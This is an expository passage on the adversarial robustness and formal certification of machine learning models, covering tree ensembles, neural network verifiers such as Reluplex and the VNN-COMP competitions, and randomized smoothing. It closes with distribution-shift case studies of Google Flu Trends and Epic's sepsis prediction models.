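Kantchelian and colleagues compared several kinds of model trained to distinguish 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and random forests misclassified at most 0.25% of the test set, compared with 1.5% for the linear models. But on 100 digits that every model classified correctly, the tree models were the easiest to fool under all four ways of measuring a change. The team could calculate the smallest change needed to fool the trees exactly, but had to search for it in the neural network, so the network may be easier to fool than the results suggest. However, the trees were also easier to fool than another accurate non-linear model that allowed an exact calculation.

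This counts against part of the linearity argument. Decision trees are highly nonlinear, so making a model less linear doesn't automatically protect it. Linearity may still be one cause among several.

Another result of the experiment is a problem for people who favour short, readable rules. A linear classifier trained to use few pixels was much more brittle than one that spread its weights, because changing a few heavily weighted pixels was enough to shift its score.

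Ordinary training makes trees fragile because it picks each split by how well it separates the examples, without considering how close they lie to the threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ten points on a plane. A horizontal split classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to the line that an attacker can push every one across. A vertical split classifies only seven correctly, but the same attacker can't push any of those seven across the line.

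Their training method scores each possible split by its worst case, in which examples near the threshold fall on whichever side does the most harm. Finding the exact worst case would take too long, so for boosted trees the algorithm tries four possibilities: no examples move, all those near the threshold go left, all go right, or all switch sides. It keeps the split whose worst result among the four is best.

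This table gives the average size of the smallest change that fools each model, with inputs scaled from 0 to 1:

| Data and model | Ordinary: change needed | Robust: change needed | Ordinary: accuracy | Robust: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, single tree | 0.173 | 0.463 | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| Diabetes, single tree | 0.060 | 0.203 | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals), single tree | 0.096 | 0.358 | 92.9% | 98.6% |
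| 2s and 6s, 1,000 boosted trees | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| RNA, 80 boosted trees | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |

The ordinary single trees are only four or five questions deep, so a person could read them. On average, changing each input by 6% of its range was enough to fool the diabetes tree. Robust training helped in every case, but its effect on accuracy is harder to judge from the small datasets. The accuracy gain on ionosphere amounts to four of 70 test records. The RNA test set has over 270,000 records, so the 8.5-point loss in accuracy there is real, and robust training added little protection.

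Protection against one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on more than 11 million attacked digits, each with at most 28 altered pixels. The resulting model was the hardest in their comparison to fool by altering a few pixels, but it was easier to fool than the original boosted trees by the other three measures. It was also much harder to check, and the exact solver was still running after a day.

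A lender could also keep several trees in reserve. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) listed every change that fooled the best small tree for a dataset and tried the same changes on other trees of nearly equal accuracy. The more a tree's predictions differed from those of the best tree, the fewer of the changes fooled it. Having many such trees makes it hard to say which one is right, but it can help after an attack, at least until the attacker learns which tree has replaced the first.

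### Certified tree ensembles in 2025

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, trained eight kinds of tree ensemble on six datasets and used an exact solver to find how many test cases each still got right under the worst permitted change. On data about fraudulent payments, a permitted change of only about 0.00015 cut the accuracy of an ordinary random forest from 77% to 10%, and that of ordinary boosted trees from 76% to 3%. The accuracy of a forest trained with GROOT, a method that accounts for the attacker when choosing each split, fell from 77% to 76%.

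The fraud data were an extreme case. On census income data, the ordinary forest lost only one point, from 85% to 84%, and GROOT did no better. The researchers had chosen the size of change for each dataset so that an ordinary forest would lose about a tenth of its accuracy. On the fraud data their final forest lost almost nine-tenths, so the result depends heavily on how one trains and tunes the forest. An ordinary ensemble's accuracy on clean data does not show whether it is robust or extremely fragile.

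Robust training and checking both take time. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that, at each step of building a tree, minimises the damage an attacker could do. In the 2025 comparison, it took 48 minutes to train on the 351 ionosphere records, compared with half a second for GROOT, and it failed to finish within two days on the larger datasets. GROOT's forests took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train. Gerlach and colleagues found that checking time rises steeply with the number and depth of the trees. On the larger datasets, deeper trees also tended to be easier to fool.

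A model can also achieve high certified accuracy by giving everyone the most common answer, since nothing an applicant changes would then affect the outcome. The researchers suspect that some of their boosted trees had moved towards doing this on the fraud data. Another method, Robust Boost, scored 78% on that data both with and without an attack. It may have found patterns that no small change can disturb, but a model that ignored its inputs would also score the same both times.

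## Certifying networks that nobody can read

The shortcuts for certifying a linear rule or a single decision tree don't work for a deep network. Researchers certify deep networks mostly through heavy computation or statistics, usually without anyone understanding what the networks have learned.

### Networks that replaced a two-gigabyte table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft is nearby, the system gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks that fit in less than 3 MB.

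Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance ρ and angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has 300 rectified linear units, the max(0, a) units described earlier. It outputs a score for each of the five pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

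Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. However many encounters they simulate, though, a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties and tried to prove them for every input in a stated range. One says that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

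if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then score(clear) > the lowest of the other four scores

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks, and the team proved it for all 42. The other three cover cases where the last advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay separated in height for at least a minute.

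### How a solver splits a unit into two cases

The small network with two hidden units described earlier shows how such a proof works:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose the network's answer is yes when its output is above 0.5, and we want to prove that the answer is yes whenever x₁ is between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.2.

A cheap first attempt is interval bound propagation, which pushes the lowest and highest possible values through the network one layer at a time. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, the bounds are

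lowest = W⁺ × (lowest inputs) + W⁻ × (highest inputs) + b

highest = W⁺ × (highest inputs) + W⁻ × (lowest inputs) + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible output is then 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the attempt fails.

The bound is correct but too loose. For the output to be 0.4, x₁ + x₂ would have to be 0.8 in one unit and 1.2 in the other. The method doesn't account for both units receiving the same sum.

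Splitting fixes this. The sum going into h₁ is always positive, so that unit is always on. The unit h₂ can be on or off, so the solver considers each case separately:

- If h₂ is off, then x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, and the output equals x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.
- If h₂ is on, then x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, and the output equals 2 − (x₁ + x₂), which also lies between 0.8 and 1.

The answer is yes in both cases, which completes the proof. Within each case the network is a linear rule, so a solver can use linear programming, a standard and efficient method for such problems.

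With 300 units, splitting every one would create 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids most of them by putting off the splits. It treats a unit's incoming sum and its output as separate variables, lets their values be inconsistent at first, and then repairs them. It splits a unit only after five repairs. After each split it tightens the bounds on the other units, which often shows that they must be on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about a tenth of the units, they didn't need to split the rest.

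Checking the head-on property on all 42 networks took just under eight hours in total and about 52,000 splits. Another property took more than four days and 1.5 million splits, and the solver still timed out on four networks.

### Why no fast method is likely to exist

Katz and colleagues also proved that finding an input that violates a property is NP-complete, even when the property consists only of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. Checking a proposed violation is easy, because one can just run the network on it. To show that finding one is hard, they used 3-SAT, as Kantchelian and colleagues had for groups of trees. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one rectified linear unit is enough to test the condition "A is true, or B is false, or C is true":

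y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + (1 − B) + C))

If at least one part holds, the sum in the inner brackets is 1 or more, the unit outputs 0 and y is 1. If no part holds, y is 0. A network can contain one such unit per condition and add up the results, so the total equals the number of conditions only when all of them hold. (The full proof uses additional units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

The difficulty therefore comes from the number of units that can switch, and the search could still be hard even if someone could explain every unit in this network perfectly. To produce this kind of certificate for the collision-avoidance networks, Reluplex needs every weight but no explanation of what the weights mean.

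### How large a network can be

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. In 2025, eight teams faced 25 groups of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 groups (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

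The collision-avoidance networks are now easy to verify. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 verification problems for these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The problems included one on which Reluplex had run out of time.

These are some of the other results from 2026:

| Network's task | Parameters | Questions settled by the best tool |
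|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting how long aircraft parts will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Generating a road scene and judging a distance in it | 0.5 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |

"Settled" means either proved or refuted. For the road scenes, only eight of the 20 answers were proofs, and only five inputs could vary. The photograph questions are harder than average because they exclude images that a basic method could already certify.

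The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. In some of the questions about it, only one pixel can change, so the parameter count is a poor measure of their difficulty. The competition's vision transformers, which are the same type of network that chatbots use, have only about 70,000 parameters. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers because transformers are difficult to verify, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

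So the tools can handle image classifiers with a few million parameters, for very small changes, some of the time. It helps if the network's training has prepared it for the proof. One common approach adds interval bounds to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × worst-case loss according to the interval bounds

A larger λ makes the network easier to certify but usually less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for six classifiers trained with a method of this type, including these four. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the tool proves stable. The last column gives the share of test images on which the tool timed out after 1,000 seconds.

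| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wide network in the second row is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. That doesn't show that it is easier to fool, because the tool's result was inconclusive for one image in seven. If most of those images turned out to be stable, the wide network would be the more robust of the two.

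### When the verifier is wrong

A certificate is reliable only if the program that produced it is. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. One tool had 955, which its author blames on a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false claims, so it overstates how often a tool "proved" something untrue.

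Rounding is a less obvious problem. Most of the proofs assume that a network uses exact arithmetic, but the chip it runs on rounds every calculation, so near a decision boundary its output can differ from that of the network in the proof. Reluplex also rounds its calculations, because exact arithmetic would be much slower, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards don't guarantee a correct result.

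Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, wrote most of Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, for its two developers over two months. The organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect, but a clean record on one set of problems doesn't prove that the tool is always right. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it. People would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the tool.

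### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each one, runs the network on every copy and takes the most common answer. The result is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, set out the guarantee, which they take from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change as long as the change to the input is shorter than

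R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB is the probability that it gets the second most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

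Suppose a network tells 3s from 7s in 784-pixel images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. We add noise with σ = 0.5 to an image of a 3, and 90% of the copies come back as 3 and 10% as 7. Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

A linear classifier shows where this number comes from. Its boundary is flat, so if 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the image, or 0.64. Moving the image straight toward the boundary by that distance puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. The theorem establishes that a flat boundary is the worst case, so no other classifier with the same 90% vote can flip over a shorter distance. The proof therefore doesn't require knowing the shape of the real boundary.

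If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 784 pixels, a radius of 0.64 allows about 0.023 per pixel, or six grey levels out of 255. The attack on 3s and 7s described earlier changed every pixel by 0.25, for a total length of 7, which is more than ten times the radius.

The radius is hard to increase much further. In practice we have to estimate pA by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty. Even if the network classified all of 10,000 noisy copies as 3, we could be 99.9% sure only that pA is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6. More noise would allow a larger radius, but it also makes the digit harder to recognise, which lowers pA.

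The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. A tiny change to an input may still make the original network misclassify it, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the majority vote every time, which takes thousands of runs per answer.

In return, the method works on any classifier that can be run. The certifier needs neither the weights nor an explanation of the model, so a company could in principle have a model certified without showing it to anyone. Of the methods covered so far, this one gives the clearest evidence that certification doesn't require a readable model.

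### Understanding that shortens a proof

These certificates mostly cover small changes to one input, or networks with only a few inputs. Proving something about a network's behaviour over all its inputs is harder, and Katz and colleagues could prove stability for every input at once only on small networks. Understanding how a network works may help with such proofs.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the idea on a very small transformer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained network's weights carry out. The transformer had one layer, and its task was to output the largest number in a list of K numbers. The team wanted to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, meaning a percentage of all possible lists on which it is guaranteed to be right.

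One could prove this without understanding how the model works, by running it on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows very fast as the lists get longer. If, for illustration, there were 64 possible numbers and each list held four, there would be 64⁴ lists, or almost 17 million.

Someone who understands the model can write a proof that needs fewer checks. Suppose the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A proof could show separately that the attention step always favours larger numbers and that the copying step works. Comparing the numbers two at a time would mean checking only 64², or 4,096, pairs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed worst-case score. With a good explanation, the guaranteed score is high and takes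 little compute to calculate.

The shorter proof usually guarantees less. The real weights never match the explanation exactly, and the proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of whatever is left over. For example, suppose the correct number leads the runner-up by 10 points according to the explanation, and four leftover parts of the calculation can each shift that lead by up to 3 points. If their effects are random, they will typically add up to about 6, and the model will still be right. But the proof has to allow for a total of 12, so it can't guarantee a correct answer for this list.

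Gross and colleagues call these leftovers "structureless errors" and say their build-up is a key obstacle. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case instead of worst-case guarantees. The resulting arguments would be shorter, but they would no longer be proofs.

Researchers can use the trade-off to score explanations, which most post-hoc methods don't offer a way to do. If two explanations of the same model lead to different guarantees, the one with the tighter bound probably describes the model more faithfully.

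Still, the evidence is preliminary, as the team says. The model has one layer and lacks components that practical transformers have. It is also small enough that a brute-force proof was practical. The team couldn't much shorten the part of the proof about what the model copies, and the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the model. The experiment supports a modest version of the certification claim, that understanding a network can reduce the computation some proofs require.

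### Deciding what to prove

Someone has to write down the property to be certified before any of these methods can start. Critics of certification object that this is the hard part, and that no model's form supplies the property. A lender's linear rule is easy to read and certify, but no one can tell from the rule which applicants ought to get a loan.

Engineers had trouble with the collision-avoidance networks even though they understood the task unusually well. One of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Of the 36 networks it applied to, 35 violated it. The engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. When another network violated a different property, they decided that the network was wrong and needed retraining,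 because its output did not match the original table. In both cases the solver returned an input that broke the formula, and only people who knew the system could say whether to fix the network or the formula.

A proven property can also be less useful than it sounds. In the head-on case above, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. The proof rules out an absurd message, but it doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that following the advice prevents collisions.

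Language is even harder. One group of problems in the 2026 competition uses small networks that screen messages to a chatbot, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a robot. Nobody can write the desired property, "recognise this question however the user phrases it", as a formula. Instead, the researchers generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also relies on the assumption that the language model's numbers capture the meaning.

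Advocates of provable safety can reply that it is enough to rule out some outcomes that everyone agrees are unacceptable, without completely defining good behaviour. These outcomes are often easy to state for physical systems. Another group of problems in the competition takes this approach to simple control tasks. The property to be checked is that the system stays within its safety limits and, once in a safe state, never leaves the set of safe states. It covers every state within the stated bounds. Three tools settled all 12 questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

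This is a good answer for machines whose physics is well understood, but the proof needs a model of how the machine behaves. In a related group of problems about a small drone, that model is itself a neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion. The proof holds for the model, and someone has to check separately how closely the real drone matches it.

Advocates can also point out that writing a property down is useful even when the property turns out to be wrong. The 35 violations made the engineers look at a tendency in their networks and decide whether they wanted it, a decision they could have avoided if the requirement had been vague.

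Readable models can help at this stage, even though their form doesn't supply the property. Before the pneumonia project, few people would have thought to require that "a history of asthma must not lower the predicted risk". Researchers learned they needed this requirement by reading a model that broke it.

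## Simple formulas when the data change: flu and sepsis prediction

Unlike an attack, a distribution shift can happen without anyone intending harm, and it can make a model wrong on most of its inputs at once. Google Flu Trends and the Epic Sepsis Model are useful tests of the reliability claim because both began as simple formulas. Google's formula estimated the amount of flu in the United States from web searches. Epic's warns hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both did much worse in use than in their developers' tests.

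### Estimating flu from a single number

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports each week what share of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, but the figures arrive one to two weeks late. In 2008, Google began publishing estimates with a delay of about a day. The idea was that people with flu symptoms search for information about them:

logit(I(t)) = α × logit(Q(t)) + ε

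I(t) is the share of doctor visits in week t for flu-like illness, Q(t) is the share of searches related to flu, and ε is the error. The logit of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the log odds, as in the pneumonia model. Training sets only the coefficient α, and the model used one value for the whole country. Patel, who helped build the model, calls it "a simple linear model" in the New York Academy of Sciences' *Epidemiologists tackle influenza with data*.

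Anyone with a calculator can simulate this model. Suppose α is 0.85 (an invented value) and 1% of searches relate to flu. The logit of 0.01 is −4.6, and 0.85 times that is −3.9, which converts back to an estimate of 2.0% of doctor visits. If the share of flu searches doubles to 2%, the estimate rises to 3.5%.

The hard part was deciding which searches count as flu searches. Patel says the team might have missed some by guessing, so it used a computer to test the 50 million most common searches in the country, each one alone as Q(t), in each of nine regions. The team fitted the formula on three-quarters of the weeks and checked how closely the estimates followed the CDC's figures in the rest. It then ranked the searches by their average performance across the regions and combined them, starting with the best. The top 45 together gave the best fit to held-out data.

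All 45 searches appeared to concern flu-like illness, but searches about high school basketball, whose season overlaps with flu season, ranked further down the top 100.

The team had 1,152 data points for choosing among those 50 million searches, or more than 43,000 candidates for each point. Requiring a search to fit all nine regions protects against a coincidence in one region, but not against searches that rise everywhere in winter for reasons other than flu. Testing on later data didn't help much either. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures over 42 weeks that the team had set aside, but those weeks included another ordinary winter, so a search that tracked cold weather would have passed.

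In 2009, a new strain of flu spread outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends missed it completely. Google revised the model that year. From August 2011 to September 2013, the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and reached more than double the CDC's figures the following winter.

### Why the link between searches and illness moved

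One common explanation was that alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13 made healthy people search for flu. That may have added to the errors, but they had begun more than a year earlier, and the revised model had performed well during previous flu scares.

Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone who looked up the flu might click on a suggested search about flu treatments, which would count as another search. If such suggestions doubled the share of flu searches in the example above while the amount of flu stayed the same, the estimate would rise from 2.0% to 3.5%.

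The evidence for this is circumstantial. The errors rose and fell with searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold, both of which the new features would encourage. But Google made 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one change.

Whatever the cause, this was what Scorzato calls a systematic error, which statistical methods alone can't estimate. Google's test on held-out weeks measured only how well the formula worked while people searched in the usual way.

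### What readability added to the diagnosis

The formula's simplicity did narrow down the possible causes. It had only one input and one coefficient, so estimates that were persistently too high meant that the share of searches related to flu had become too high for the amount of illness. In a model with hundreds of inputs, any of them could have caused the error.

But the formula's one input, Q(t), was a sum of 45 searches, and Google never published the list. The few examples it released appeared misleading, since they had little relation to Google's estimates or the CDC's figures. In Lipton's terms, outsiders could simulate the formula given Q(t), but they couldn't decompose Q(t). They had to infer the searches using Google Correlate, a public tool that finds searches whose popularity follows a given series of numbers. The clue about flu treatments came from this tool. It covered only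 national data, although Google had chosen the original terms by region.

Researchers could do most of the diagnosis without seeing Google's flu model. Comparing its estimates with the CDC's reports revealed the errors, and would have done the same for a deep network. The comparison also showed that one week's error predicted the next week's, so Google could have corrected the estimates without knowing the cause. Although Google's engineers could read every search term in the model, its estimates still ran high for two years.

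### A sepsis formula that hospitals couldn't read

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a black box only because Epic kept the formula secret, as is the case with COMPAS.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation and related reports, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

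According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It nevertheless sent alerts for 18% of all stays. The bottom row of this table is worked out from the published percentages:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | About 6,100 | About 29,800 |

Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

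The formula did better on Epic's patients than on Michigan's partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from this difference in definitions.

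The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00, the model's score jumps at 2:15, and the hospital's records date the sepsis to 6:00. A test against those records would count the jump as a warning almost four hours early, even though it only reflected the doctor's existing suspicion. The input is also unreliable because its relationship to sepsis changes whenever doctors become quicker or slower to prescribe antibiotics.

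Publishing the weights would have helped here. A doctor who saw a large positive weight on antibiotic orders would probably have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or picking up that a doctor already suspected it. But Epic had the weights all along and released the model anyway. And a hospital could not have worked out from the weights that the model's AUC would be 0.63 on its own patients; it had to run the model on them to find out.

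*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that when the same model was tested at other hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The coefficients were the same everywhere, so the differences came from the patients, the hospitals' routines and the ways researchers defined sepsis.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with boosted trees, which are harder to read, and let each hospital system adjust the model to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

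| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version, run silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one outperformed it in every system. A hospital still can't adopt another hospital's threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

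Some of these numbers overstate the new model's performance. Epic advises against using its scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts may also have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

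The comparison can't establish that a black box handled new hospitals better than a readable formula did, although it looks that way. Epic changed the type of model and introduced local training at the same time, and it also tried to fix earlier problems with the method. Separating these effects would require testing a locally trained logistic regression and an unadjusted version of the boosted trees. Wong and colleagues couldn't test the latter because all four systems had adjusted the trees before using them. A logistic regression is easy to refit, and local training might have restored much of its accuracy.

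In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) hid the model's scores so that alerts could not influence doctors. They trained the second version of the model on visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits there in 2024. They found no decline in performance over the nearly six-month test.

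Their results also show how much a model's AUC can depend on the definition of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one researchers mostly use, and 0.85 under the CDC's. This 0.09 spread makes it more plausible that a change of definition explains a good part of the first version's disappointing result at Michigan.

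The AUC also depends on the mix of patients. Two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to recognise as low risk. Among patients admitted to hospital, the AUC under the researchers' definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, a blood test they use when they suspect sepsis. These lower figures are more relevant to a hospital that wants to find sepsis before its doctors do.

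### A smaller drop and a higher final score

The claim that simple models hold up better on new data can mean that their accuracy drops less or that they are more accurate on the new data. In an invented example, a readable model has an AUC of 0.78 at the hospital that built it and 0.76 at the next one, while a black box goes from 0.90 to 0.84. The readable model's AUC drops less, but the second hospital's patients are still better off with the black box. A small drop alone doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that gives every patient the same risk has an AUC of 0.5 at every hospital.

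A hospital that can test both models on its own patients should therefore choose by the final score. The size of the drop matters if the hospital can't run that test and must rely on the developer's figure. The first version of Epic's model did badly on this measure, scoring 0.63, which is 0.13 below the bottom of the range Epic had reported. For the second version, Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, and the lowest of the four outside results was 0.82, or 0.01 below that range.

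Large drops in performance seem to be common among Epic's models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five models that predict events such as sepsis, readmission and missed appointments. Their AUCs were lower than Epic had reported and varied widely. The review didn't compare readable models with black boxes, so it doesn't show whether performance drops more for one kind than the other. It recommends that each hospital test and adjust a model locally.

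### When structure should help

Statisticians split the data a model sees into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes which inputs occur, and P(y | x) describes how the outcome depends on them. If only P(x) changes, a formula that correctly describes this dependence will keep working, even on inputs unlike any in the training data. If P(y | x) changes, as it did when people began searching differently, the old formula is wrong, even if it is transparent.

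For example, a car that slows down at 7 metres per second squared needs v²/14 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. Suppose all the training data come from cars travelling at 25 or 50 km/h, and we use three models to predict the braking distance at 100 km/h.

| Speed | True distance | Square law | Straight line | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
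| 50 km/h | 14 m | 14 m | 14 m | 14 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 55 m | 34 m | 14 m |

All three models fit the training data perfectly and are easy to read. Only the square law is correct at the new speed, because it is the true relation. The tree's training data included no speeds above 50, so it repeats its answer for 50. The straight line, which has the simplest formula, is wrong by 21 metres.

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes work half as well. P(y | x) has changed, and the square law is wrong too, because it predicts 55 metres and the car needs 110. But the distance is still proportional to the square of the speed, so a single measurement on the wet road is enough to find the new constant and make the law right at every speed. A formula with the true structure therefore helps even when the relation changes, provided that someone notices the change and knows which part of the formula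 to adjust.

A monotonic constraint is a weaker kind of structure that requires the output never to fall (or never to rise) as an input increases. For example, a lender might require that more late payments never improve an applicant's score. Without this constraint, if the few past applicants with six late payments all happened to repay, the fitted curve could rate six as safer than five, and next year's applicants with six would benefit from that coincidence.

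A constraint can't supply the right values. The tree's prediction of 14 metres at 100 km/h is wrong, but it satisfies the rule that braking distance never falls with speed. Google's formula also satisfied a constraint of this kind, since with a positive α more flu searches always meant a higher estimate. A constraint also needs a justification from outside the data. Requiring that asthma never lower a pneumonia patient's predicted risk would contradict the hospital records, and justifying that requirement depends on knowing that patients with asthma received intensive care.

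The flu data also contain a measured success for simple structure. Flu spreads from person to person, so the amount of it this week depends on the amount in recent weeks, however people use search engines. A plain model that used only the CDC's delayed reports and the time of year had a smaller average error than Google Flu Trends:

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
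| Delayed CDC reports and time of year | 0.311 |
| Both together, corrected for Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

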